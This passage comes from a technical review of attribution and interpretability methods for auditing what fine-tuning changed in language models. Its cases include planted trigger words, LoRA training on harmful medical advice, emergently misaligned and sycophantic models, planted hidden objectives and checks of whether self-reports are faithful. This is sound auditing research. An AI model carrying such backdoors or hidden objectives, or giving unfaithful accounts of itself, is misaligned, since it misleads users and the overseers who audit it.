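Success on a simple rule didn't carry over to harder ones. In the LSTM, gradient times input found the single planted word every time on all three datasets. On full film reviews, its precision fell to 0.35 for the word-in-context rule. A trial run with one obvious trigger word is therefore weak evidence that a method would find a rule combining several words.

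An auditor may also have to read much further down the ranking than precision suggests. Bastings and colleagues measured how far down one has to read to find all of a rule's words. In BERT, for the ordered pair in full film reviews, the average was 2 words when ranking by the length of the gradient and 190 with zero-baseline integrated gradients. An auditor who read only the top ten words from integrated gradients would usually miss at least part of the rule.

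These results come from a single training run of each model. The researchers used a control model, trained on the original data, to check accuracy, but they did not subtract its attributions from those they measured in the model that had learned the rule.

Subtraction would also be a problem for the gradient's length, the score that did best on BERT, because the length, unlike the gradient itself, is not linear in the model. Suppose a word's gradient is $(3, 4)$ in the earlier model and $(-3, -4)$ in the later one, so that the word now pushes the output in the opposite direction. Both vectors have length 5, so subtracting the lengths gives zero. Subtracting the vectors first and then taking the length gives 10. An auditor can do this if both models use the same embeddings, but Bastings and colleagues' results don't show how well it would work.

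### A trigger word tracked through training

In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) tracked how attributions changed from one epoch (one pass through the training data) to the next. He fine-tuned two small transformers, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs on two tasks: classifying the sentiment of film-review sentences and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. In one version of each task, he started 80% of the training examples with a made-up trigger word that matched the label.

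After every epoch, Dhayalkar computed gradient times input and measured the trigger's share of the total absolute attribution, averaged over 200 training examples that contained the trigger. He reports that this share rose to a peak around the third epoch while validation accuracy stayed high, and he illustrates this with curves from one representative seed. He concludes that attributions can expose a shortcut that accuracy does not reveal.

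The ground truth in this experiment is the known training data, from which the models could have learned to use the trigger. Dhayalkar did not check whether they did, for instance by adding the wrong trigger to a text and seeing if the prediction switched. The trigger also always came first, and Kamp and colleagues found with ModernBERT that an attribution method can favour the first token even when no position is informative. A control model trained with a random word at the start of its examples would show how much of the trigger's share of the attribution came from its position.

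The validation texts contained no triggers, so high accuracy on them is weak evidence of whether the models used the shortcut. But peak accuracy was 1.3 to 4.4 points lower in the models trained with triggers than in those trained without them. Someone with both versions would have had a reason to look more closely before computing any attributions.

Dhayalkar also measured explanation drift, the change in the ranking of words from one epoch to the next. If $\rho_t(x)$ is the Spearman correlation between the attributions for text $x$ at epochs $t-1$ and $t$, the drift is

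$$D_t = \mathbb{E}_x\big[1 - \rho_t(x)\big].$$

He defines the "reasoning stabilization point" as the first epoch at which the average of $D_t$ and $D_{t+1}$ is at or below the run's median drift. This was epoch 3 in every run, with or without triggers, for both models and both tasks.

This consistency is probably a product of the definition. Five epochs give four drift values, $D_2$ to $D_5$. If drift falls steadily, the median is the average of the middle two:

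$$\text{median} = \frac{D_3 + D_4}{2}$$

The average at epoch 2, $(D_2 + D_3)/2$, is above this threshold, and the average at epoch 3 equals it. Every steadily falling curve therefore counts as stable from epoch 3. This is true of drifts of 0.60, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, but also of 0.60, 0.59, 0.58 and 0.57, where the drift has barely fallen. A threshold taken from outside the run, such as the drift between two models that differ only in their seeds, would avoid this problem.

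### From instruction tuning to reinforcement learning

Ordinary alignment training has no planted rule to check against, so studies of it rely on weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues could compare their scores only with measured behaviour, namely whether a response followed the instruction. Another study from 2023, *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, compared LLaMA with two instruction-tuned versions, Vicuna and Alpaca. It measured attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different tokens, rather than attribution. Adding an instruction to a sentence changed the attention patterns of all three models. In the deeper layers, the change shrank in LLaMA but grew in the two tuned models. Instruction tuning thus seems to have strengthened a response that the base model already had, which an auditor looking only at Vicuna could have mistaken for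 a new one.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* covers more of the training process. It follows Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open language model, through supervised fine-tuning on example responses, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse responses, and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The researchers collected cases where an early checkpoint failed to follow an instruction. For each case, they found the token where the response went wrong and an alternative token that would have corrected it. They used a variant of LRP to explain the wrong token's logit minus the alternative's at later checkpoints.

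A part of the prompt with a positive score favoured the mistake. The scores fell during training, mostly early in supervised fine-tuning. The scores for the task description and the response so far changed most, while those for the instruction fell more steadily. DPO lowered all three scores further, and reinforcement learning changed them less. The paper describes this as evidence that training corrected the failures by systematically changing what the model relied on.

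Part of the pattern follows from the method, because LRP divides the logit difference among the input tokens, and when the difference falls, some tokens' scores have to fall too. The close match between the two curves is therefore weak evidence that the reason for the output changed, even though this variant doesn't preserve the total exactly. The way the scores are split among the three parts of the text is more informative.

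The choice of cases also favours the later checkpoints. Even if every checkpoint made the same number of mistakes, but on different prompts, cases selected because an early checkpoint failed on them would seem to improve. Selecting a second set of cases where the final checkpoint fails, and following them back through earlier checkpoints, would help separate progress from this selection effect.

In the paper's one direct check on its attributions, masking an average of about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to make a model stop predicting the wrong token. This supports the scores as explanations of individual mistakes, but it doesn't test how the scores changed during training.

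Other failures had no visible explanation in the input. In one mathematics problem, a small Qwen3 model had to continue "$(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$" and chose the digit 0 instead of 1. The model miscalculated, and no word in the prompt was obviously responsible. Many of the mathematics failures stayed unexplained even after the researchers traced the scores through the model's layers. If training damaged a model's arithmetic, comparing input attributions could easily miss the cause.

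### Three ways to fine-tune on the same data

The fine-tuning method can also affect attributions. Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model to turn building regulations into Python scripts. They made one version by updating all the weights and another with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. They made a third with QLoRA, which also stores the frozen weights at lower precision.

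For each of 79 regulations, they removed one word at a time and measured the drop in the log-probability of a fixed script. All three versions therefore had the same target output, unlike in many comparisons of generated text. The average cosine similarity between attributions was 0.45 for LoRA and QLoRA, and 0.29 for full fine-tuning and either of the other two.

Attributions agreed only moderately even between the two most similar models, which were trained on the same data. Shi and colleagues infer that full fine-tuning leads a model to interpret regulations differently. In an example about pumped drainage, the fully fine-tuned model concentrated attribution on "pumping capacity" and "rainfall intensity", whereas the other two models spread it over more words. They suggest the wider spread may reflect uncertainty or weaker learning.

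This interpretation rests on the words looking relevant to a human reader. No planted rule or further experiment establishes that the fully fine-tuned model depended on them more. The comparison also used only one model per training method, so the noise floor is unknown, and different seeds alone might have produced similarities this low. If the difference between methods is real, a LoRA placebo would be a poor control for a fully fine-tuned model.

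### The medical-advice experiment

The headache audit was part of a larger experiment. Ciaperoni and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune four instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on harmful medical advice that played down symptoms and discouraged people from seeking timely help. They report most results for the smallest model, a version of Qwen2.5. They also trained a placebo model with the same LoRA settings on correct medical advice.

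The first test measured behaviour on 93 prompts describing urgent medical situations. A response counted as recommending urgent care if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, with allowance for negations. The original model recommended urgent care for 29.0% of the prompts and the harmful model for 10.8%, a fall of 18.3 points (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 29.0). With other training seeds, the harmful model's rate stayed between 8.6% and 10.8%. The placebo's rate was 36.6%, not a statistically significant rise over the original.

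This part of the experiment is strong because the researchers knew what the training data contained, measured the change in behaviour, repeated the training, and had a suitable control. The harmful model's rate was 25.8 points below the placebo's, so further medical training alone doesn't explain the fall. The phrase list may have missed good advice that was worded differently, which would make all the rates too low, but the researchers used the same list for every model.

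There is much less evidence for the attribution claim. Ciaperoni and colleagues computed integrated gradients with a zero-embedding baseline for each token of a generated response and combined the scores for each prompt word. They show the result only for the headache prompt, which they call representative.

"Mild" ranked first in all three training runs. This is unlikely to be an accident of the seed, since three unrelated rankings of a ten-word prompt would agree on the top word only one time in 100. But medical fine-tuning in general could have produced the same agreement, whether or not the advice was harmful.

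The placebo could have tested this, but the researchers report no attribution scores for it. They used it only for behavioural measurements and a later experiment on the model's internal activations. Sound medical advice might also have raised the score for "mild", since severity matters to a doctor.

Even a control as large as the placebo may leave many irrelevant differences. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applied the same analysis of internal features to harmful and harmless fine-tunes, and most of the features with the most extreme shifts still seemed unrelated to alignment.

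Each model's scores explain its own response, as in the comparison of LLaMA and Vicuna by Wu and colleagues. Across the evaluation prompts, the average similarity between the two models' responses was 0.72, on a scale where identical texts score 1. If the harmful model wrote that "a mild headache usually passes" and the original wrote that "headaches have many causes", "mild" could score higher in the harmful model simply because its response repeats the word.

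The effect of the zero baseline is also unclear, because Ciaperoni and colleagues do not report either model's output on it. They report attribution scores only for the smallest of the four models.

The rise of "mild" is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, supported mainly by its fit with the behaviour. An auditor who knew that the training data played down symptoms would expect such a word to matter, and might have been less likely to show a different top word in a figure.

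### Replacing the model's internal activations

Ciaperoni and colleagues had stronger evidence about where the model had changed. They compared the activations of the original and harmful models at each of the 24 layers, using a similarity measure, linear CKA. The activations differed little in the early layers and most at layer 22, the third from the end. The pattern was almost the same when they reworded the prompts or changed the training seed.

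They then used activation patching, which replaces one model's activations at a chosen layer with another's while it writes a response. The percentages are rates of recommending urgent care:

| Model that writes the response | Unpatched | Patched at layer 22 | Source of the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10.8% | 22.6% | Original |
| Original | 29.0% | 10.8% | Harmful |
| Placebo | 36.6% | 28.0% | Original |

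Patching the harmful model restored 11.8 of the 18.3 points it had lost, and results were similar for all three training seeds. Patching at layer 3 restored nothing, leaving the rate at 7.5%. Patching the harmful model's activations into the original lowered the original's rate to the harmful model's level. A language model acting as a judge also rated the harmful model's responses safer after patching, with the score rising from 1.97 to 3.73 out of 5. The original scored 3.57.

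These results show that the activations at layer 22 carry much of the difference in behaviour, but not that the difference begins there. Only two layers remain after layer 22, so its activations already contain most of the information that determines the model's next-token prediction. Ciaperoni and colleagues similarly note that patching the final layer of the larger models would trivially reproduce the original model's responses. In two of the larger models, they patched layers in the first half of the network, and the responses still moved toward the original model's, which makes the general result more convincing.

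They also tried steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a fixed direction in its activations. A simple classifier using layer 22 activations distinguished the original model's responses from the harmful model's with more than 90% accuracy. Subtracting the direction the classifier had learned made the harmful model's advice safer in the example they print. They don't report the steered model's urgent-care rate, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

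In another analysis, the researchers looked for the training examples that best explained a response in which the harmful model advised someone to relax and wait. They compared the direction in which each example would change the LoRA weights with the direction that would make the response more likely. The closest match described shortness of breath and jaw discomfort, blamed them on anxiety or muscle strain, and advised waiting. Most of the other top ten examples also advised delaying care. This plausibly links the behaviour to the training data, but a dataset full of such advice would contain many similar examples whichever ones had influenced the response.

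Neither patching nor steering tests the claim about "mild", because both could work just as well if the harmful model gave reassuring answers whatever words the prompt contained. The researchers' sample audit report leaves "mild" out of its possible chain of causes, which runs from the fine-tuning through layer 22 and weaker representations of acute symptoms to the fall in urgent-care advice.

### A change in sensitivity that the placebo shared

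An appendix to the same paper does test the effect of particular words, though with a different model and a different phrase. Ciaperoni and colleagues treated an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a black box, using only its written responses. They gave it the 93 urgent prompts with and without the added clause "but it's probably something serious", and measured how much the clause raised the rate of urgent-care advice:

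$$\eta = B_{\text{clause}} - B_{\text{neutral}}$$

$B$ is the percentage of responses that recommend urgent care. $\eta$ is an occlusion score for the whole clause, averaged over prompts, with the model's behaviour as the target output. Subtracting the original model's $\eta$ from a fine-tuned model's gives a delta attribution.

In the original model, the clause significantly raised the rate from 46.2%; the confidence interval for the increase was 2.2 to 17.2 percentage points. In the model trained on harmful medical advice, the rate rose only from 2.2% to 3.2%. This suggests that the training made the model less responsive to signs of danger.

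The placebo in this test was a copy trained on creative writing unrelated to medicine. Its normal rate was 48.4%, close to the original's, but the clause raised it by only about 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The clause's effect on the harmful model was not distinguishable from its effect on the placebo. Ciaperoni and colleagues conclude that anyone who compared the harmful model only with the original would have wrongly attributed the loss of sensitivity to the medical training.

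This before-and-after comparison suggests more than the evidence supports. The harmful training could still have had a specific effect on sensitivity, because the confidence interval for the difference between the harmful and placebo models runs from −12.9 to 7.5 points. With 93 prompts, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

The loss of sensitivity may also depend on the scale. In log-odds, a rise from 2.2% to 3.2% is about 0.39, the same as a rise from 46.2% to 56%, which is near the middle of the range for the original model. The clause could therefore have affected the harmful model as strongly as the original, and the low starting rate could have hidden the effect. One percentage point is a single response out of 93, so the data can't show whether this happened. For an auditor with access to it, the log-probability of a fixed recommendation to seek urgent care would be a more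 sensitive target.

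## Attributing to internal features instead of input words

An attribution score for the word "mild" gives an auditor no information about prompts without that word. Some researchers instead attribute outputs to features inside the model, because the same feature can be active on many prompts. If a model had a feature for playing down symptoms, it might be active on prompts containing "mild", "a bit sore" or "it's probably nothing", and an auditor could average its attribution score over all of them.

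Researchers usually look for such features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations at one layer as a sum of a few directions:

$$a \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $a$ is the activation vector at one token, $b$ is a constant vector, and $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, also called a latent. The number $z_j$ is the latent's strength at that token and is zero for nearly all latents. People name a latent by reading the texts that activate it most, so the name is an interpretation.

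### Scoring a latent

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe how they do this at OpenAI. They take a prompt and a fixed completion, and ask how much the loss on the completion would rise if the activation along a latent's direction returned to its average. A higher loss means a less likely completion. Their SAEs typically have 2 million latents, far too many to test one at a time, so they estimate the rise from the gradient:

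$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation at prompt token $t$, $\bar a$ is the average activation over a large set of prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $a_t$. The score is gradient times input, with the average activation as the baseline. If moving one unit along the direction lowers the loss by 0.5, and the activation is 3 units above average, the score is 1.5.

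The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the actual activation and the average. Suppose the completion's probability is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the activation along the latent's direction. Suppose also that $s$ is 6 on this prompt and 0 on average. Setting $s$ to 0 would raise the loss by 0.69, but the formula gives 0.015, because the probability has levelled off near 1. Integrated gradients would correct this but would take more computation.

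Latents that switch on or off cause a different error. Many SAEs use a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ latents with the largest scores at each token and sets the rest to zero. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) set one latent to zero and checked which latents were active in the next layer's SAE. The active latents changed in 74–89% of cases across five public pairs of SAEs for small language models. The usual first-order prediction assumes that the same latents stay active. For one pair, its median error was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Applying the TopK rule again after the predicted changes reduced the error to 0.121.

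That correction helps with tracing how latents affect one another, but it didn't help Li predict the model's output. On a grammar task, predictions from the corrected latents had an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the uncorrected ones and 0.237 for predicting no change. This is probably because an SAE reproduces activations imperfectly, and the part it leaves out changes too. An auditor interested in outputs is better off estimating the effect on them directly, as the OpenAI formula does.

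### Attribution against change in activation

OpenAI researchers previously compared models before and after a harmful fine-tune by finding the latents whose activations changed most. They then steered the model with each one to see whether its behaviour changed. But a latent can become much more active without affecting that behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested whether they could choose better candidates by using attribution.

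Their first model was trained on inaccurate health information and became misaligned well beyond health. They collected 35 pairs of its completions, each pair containing one misaligned and one acceptable response to the same prompt. Their second model sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they collected 148 pairs for it. For each latent, they subtracted its score for the acceptable completion from its score for the undesirable one, averaged this difference over the pairs, and kept the 100 latents with the largest averages.

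This difference is not a delta attribution. If $C$ is the undesirable completion, $C'$ the acceptable one, and A and B the earlier and later models, the two quantities are

$$\underbrace{\delta_B(C) - \delta_B(C')}_{\text{two completions, one model}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\delta_B(C) - \delta_A(C)}_{\text{one completion, two models}}.$$

The OpenAI difference helps explain why a model wrote one completion and not the other, but a latent with a high value may have worked the same way before fine-tuning.

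For comparison, the researchers took the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate, aligned one. They steered with these latents and with those chosen by attribution, and GPT-5 graded the results. In both cases, more of the latents chosen by attribution could weaken the behaviour in the misaligned model or produce it in the aligned one, and their average effect was larger.

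The same latent had the highest attribution difference in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than steering with any other latent on either list. It is most active on heated political arguments, and steering with it made completions aggressive and inflammatory, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of attribution itself. The researchers built the attribution list from completions they had already sorted by the behaviour they wanted to explain, while the activation list came from a general comparison of two models that could differ in many other ways.

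*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) provides stronger evidence that activations are a poor guide to effects. If two latents are always active together but only one affects the output, their activations correlate equally well with the output, even though removing the other latent does nothing. The researchers removed single latents in four language models, on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic, and checked whether two methods correctly predicted the direction of the effect. The gradient estimate was right in 91–97% of cases, while a linear fit between the latent's activation and the output was right in only 17–35%.

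The second range is below 50% partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. The linear fit used only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no effect for any latent that was active only on earlier tokens. Sets of up to ten latents chosen by attribution also had larger average effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation. The estimates became unreliable for strong interventions. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a latent's maximum activation, most effects differed from the estimate by more than half its size.

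### Telling honest self-reports from guesses

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) used internal attributions to compare models with a known difference in behaviour. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose between options, such as two hotels, for fictional characters with hidden preferences. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute, such as noise or room size. They call a model faithful if its answers match its choices.

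Early in training, the preferences implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. By a later checkpoint, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its preferences.

The researchers froze both checkpoints and trained small LoRA adapters on top, each for one new character. This gave 32 pairs of adapters with the same training data and starting weights. Only the adapters on the late checkpoint were faithful. For every adapter, the researchers used integrated gradients to score its components twice, once for making choices and once for reporting preferences, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores.

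The average similarity was 0.34 for faithful adapters and 0.08 for unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). This fits the idea that a faithful model uses the same internal information for both tasks. Both sets of scores refer to the same adapter, so the researchers didn't have to match components between models.

Similarity varied widely within the groups, with standard deviations of 0.26 for faithful adapters and 0.10 for unfaithful ones. If both distributions were normal, a random faithful adapter would score higher than a random unfaithful one about 82% of the time. Atkinson and colleagues therefore say their method distinguishes groups, not individual models.

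Another problem is that all the faithful adapters shared one frozen checkpoint and all the unfaithful ones shared another, so the confidence interval covers variation between characters but not between checkpoints. The late checkpoint's longer training could also have raised similarity for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Among 100 characters examined within the early checkpoint, where faithfulness varied by character, the correlation between similarity and faithfulness was only 0.20, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.38.

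The result also depended on how many integration steps they used to calculate the attributions. With one step, the difference between the groups was 0.06 and not significant. It was 0.10 with three steps, 0.31 with four and 0.26 with the seven they used in the main analysis. A first-order estimate, which takes less compute, might have missed the difference.

### Why both models need the same features

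A delta attribution for latents requires the same latent in both models, and training a separate SAE on each model doesn't provide this. Li trained SAEs with different random seeds on one small language model, Pythia-70M. Only 20% of the directions in one SAE closely matched a single direction in another. Combining several directions from one SAE reproduced 85% of the other's attribution graph, which records how latents in one layer affect those in the next. The share fell to 47% when Li kept only the latents that were active in the SAE supplying the directions. Since the language model was the same, someone comparing two models with separate SAEs could mistake such differences for effects of training.

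The simplest remedy is to use one SAE for both models. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. The share of variance that the SAEs failed to explain rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to chats, and by another 2–3% when the activations came from the chat model. They conclude that fine-tuning creates few new features and mostly changes when existing ones are active.

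They tested this on refusals in Gemma-2-2B. For each version of the model, they found the 64 latents that responded most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones. The two sets shared only five latents. When they removed a direction combining the chat model's 64 latents from its activations, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. An SAE that was not trained on the chat model could therefore capture an important effect of alignment training, but only partially, because the combined direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the model's refusal direction.

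Even when both models share an SAE, the auditor still has to choose a baseline. Suppose that training raises a latent's activation on a prompt from 3 to 7 and its average activation from 1 to 5. If each model's baseline is its own average, the activation is 2 above baseline both before and after training. With equal gradients, the delta attribution is then zero, although the latent has become much more active. If both models use the average from before training, the activation goes from 2 above baseline to 6 above, and the change is visible. The shared average suits an auditor looking for a general shift, while separate averages show whether the latent distinguishes this prompt from others.

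### Shared features that look new

An SAE trained only on the earlier model may have no latent for something that the later model learned. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024 to learn features from both models at once. Leaving out the constant terms, a crosscoder approximates the activations of a base and a chat model as

$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

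Each latent has one strength, $f_j$, and a separate direction for each model. If its base direction has almost no length, the latent seems to exist only in the chat model. The usual measure is

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)}\right),$$

which is about 0.5 for a shared latent. Values above 0.9 count as chat-only.

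Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many chat-only latents are artefacts of the original training method. That method adds an L1 penalty of $f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$ to the loss to keep few latents active, and this penalty can shrink a weak direction to zero. Suppose a feature has a true strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and fix $f_j$ at 1. With a penalty weight of 1, training sets each direction's length $m$ to minimize $(c - m)^2 + m$, where $c$ is the true strength. The best length is $c - 0.5$, or zero if that is negative. The lengths are therefore 0.5 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, so $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ is 1 and the feature looks new, whereas the true strengths would give 0.8.

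Splitting a shared feature into two latents also doesn't increase the penalty. A single latent with a direction of length 1 in each model adds $2f_j$ to the loss. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with a direction of length 1 and the same strength $f_j$, together add the same amount.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues found the scale at which each latent's chat direction best fit the base model's activations, and divided it by the scale that best fit the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 latents classified as chat-only were not specific to the chat model.

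They fixed this by replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active latents across a batch of text. This removes the pressure to shrink weak directions, and splitting a feature now takes up two of those latents. Most of the latents that appeared chat-only in the new crosscoder were in fact chat-specific.

They also tested whether the latents mattered for behaviour. They added latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer this brought the predictions to the chat model's. Of the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the bottom half closed only 6%. In the original crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

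A crosscoder still can't distinguish a feature that training created from an old one that now responds to different text, and Galichin and colleagues argue that the latter is more common. The prompt format also matters, since about 40% of the chat-only latents were mainly active on chat-template tokens.

*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK crosscoders because of these artefacts. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) keeps the older type of penalty. It reports that supervised fine-tuning quickly introduces many specialized features while reinforcement learning changes less, but some of those specialized features may be shared ones that the penalty made look new. Its "model attribution score" is also easy to misread, because it measures each model's share of a latent's total direction length rather than the latent's effect on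 any output.

BatchTopK reduces false alarms but may miss the effects of narrow training. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), BatchTopK crosscoders found a latent that affected the trained behaviour in only four of ten narrowly fine-tuned models, while a version designed for small changes found one in all ten. The paper counts the six failures as "false positives", but they are missed changes.

### Comparing a model with a panel of others

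Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, use a panel of four instruction-tuned models as the reference for auditing another model. They train one shared set of features, the atlas, on the panel and fit a linear map from the atlas to the audited model's activations. They then train a separate SAE on whatever the map fails to reproduce. Its latents represent what the panel doesn't account for.

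To test the method, they used LoRA to plant three objectives in a Mistral model and a Qwen model, including promoting a fictional dessert and arguing for Ptolemy's astronomy. They ranked latents by how much more active they were on transcripts that showed the objective than on control transcripts. With this method, a latent for the planted objective came first in all six runs, three with each model. On Mistral, the best relevant latent ranked 12th on average with an ordinary SAE and 9th with a crosscoder.

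The method compares activations rather than attributing outputs to latents, so the ranking alone can't establish that a latent caused the behaviour. Wu and Che tested causation separately by subtracting the directions of the six highest-ranked latents as the model generated text. This reduced the rate of the planted behaviour from 100% to zero, though it sometimes made answers generic.

The audit was also much easier because the researchers already had prompts that triggered each objective. They trained their second SAE on the resulting transcripts, where the objective appeared throughout. This may explain part of its advantage over the ordinary SAE and the crosscoder, which needed 400 million tokens of training. An auditor looking for an unknown objective would first have to find prompts that reveal it. The choice of reference models also matters, because a harmful behavior shared by all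 four would look normal.

### Whether the latents are real features

All of these methods assume that the latents correspond to something the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested this with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all of the recovered features were the most frequent ones. This is a serious weakness for auditing narrow training, because a backdoor trigger or a planted objective is rare in ordinary text.

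The researchers also trained partly random SAEs on real language models. In one version, every direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. These baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on standard tests:

| Test | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
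| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A direction held to a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 can still turn by up to 37 degrees, so the baselines could learn to some extent. Even so, good results on these tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

The attribution formula estimates the effect of moving along any direction, including a random one, so a poor SAE doesn't make it wrong but may make the latent's name misleading. An auditor can check for this by computing delta attributions for random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the latents' directions. If these are as large as the delta attributions for the top latents, the SAE has not singled out what training changed. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared their steering results with those for randomly chosen latents from the same SAE, which doesn't show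 whether the SAE's directions are better than random ones.

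## How to check an attribution difference by intervention

A delta attribution suggests which words or internal features a model may have come to rely on. To test whether the model does rely on a given word or feature, an auditor has to change that word or feature and measure what happens to the output.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* how much this second step can matter. They fine-tuned a small language model to predict from the written results of five analysis tools whether an immune-cell receptor binds to a protein fragment. On new fragments, the model ranked a random binding pair above a random non-binding one 81% of the time. A model without the tool results did no better than chance, so the fine-tuned model seemed to be using scientific evidence.

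The researchers then trained simple text classifiers on each tool's results. One tool's results partly predicted the right answer through fragments of database identifiers in file names. This showed that a shortcut existed, but not that the language model used it. When they replaced every identifier with a placeholder and ran the same model again, its score fell from 81% to 50%. Replacing the protein sequences with placeholders instead gave a score of 82%, so placeholders alone didn't cause the drop. The redaction may still have removed other information, and swapping real identifiers between examples would have kept the text more natural.

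### The edit test

To learn what training changed, an auditor makes the same edit for both models. If $x$ is the original prompt and $\tilde{x}$ the edited one, the test quantity is

$$T = \big[f_B(\tilde{x}) - f_B(x)\big] - \big[f_A(\tilde{x}) - f_A(x)\big],$$

the later model's response to the edit minus the earlier model's. If training raised the output equally for every prompt, $T$ is zero. The edit should put in a real alternative, because using the occlusion baseline would only reproduce the occlusion delta attribution with its sign reversed.

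The text should also stay fluent. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that placeholders made most texts look abnormal to an instruction-tuned model, while fluent replacements mostly didn't. Their results also show how little a high score can mean. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens in film-review sentences, a tenth of the text at a time, until the classification changed or they reached half the text. With one of their editor models, the averages were:

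| Tokens replaced first | Task-fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Highest gradient length | 33.5% | 41.4% |
| Highest integrated-gradients score | 45.7% | 44.7% |
| Random tokens | 44.6% | 44.8% |

Integrated gradients did no better than random choice for either model, but the researchers used only five integration steps, and more might have helped. On news articles, no method consistently beat random choice for the instruction-tuned model.

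This example of the edit test uses invented numbers. An auditor gives both models the prompt "I have a mild headache, probably from stress. What should I do?" The target output is the log-probability of a fixed reassuring reply minus that of a fixed reply recommending a medical check. It is 1.0 in the earlier model and 4.0 in the later one. "Mild" has the largest delta attribution, and "stress" ranks fourth.

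| Edit | Delta attribution | Earlier model's output | Later model's output | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mild" to "severe" | +0.9 | 1.0 to −1.0 | 4.0 to 1.9 | −0.1 |
| "stress" to "a fall" | +0.3 | 1.0 to 0.2 | 4.0 to 1.2 | −2.0 |
| "I have" to "I've got" (harmless) | 0.0 | 1.0 to 1.1 | 4.0 to 3.9 | −0.2 |

"Mild" fails the test. Both models become about 2 points less reassuring when the headache is severe instead of mild, and the difference between them is no larger than it was for the harmless edit. "Stress" passes, because replacing it lowers the later model's output by 2.8 and the earlier model's by 0.8. The later model seems to have learned to be more reassuring when a symptom has a harmless explanation. "Mild" could still have ranked first if, for instance, training had changed how the model responds to a zero embedding in that position.

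A single edit tests only one contrast, so the auditor should choose several replacements before seeing any outputs, try them on several prompts, and compare the results with those of many harmless edits. The auditor should also edit words that could have the same effect, such as "stress" and an added "it's nothing serious", both separately and together.

If the claim is about particular training data, the placebo model replaces the earlier model in the formula, as it did when Ciaperoni and colleagues tested an added warning clause.

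### Patching activations between versions

Auditors with access to a model's internals can intervene there too. *Weight Patching* (2026) defines patching between two versions as

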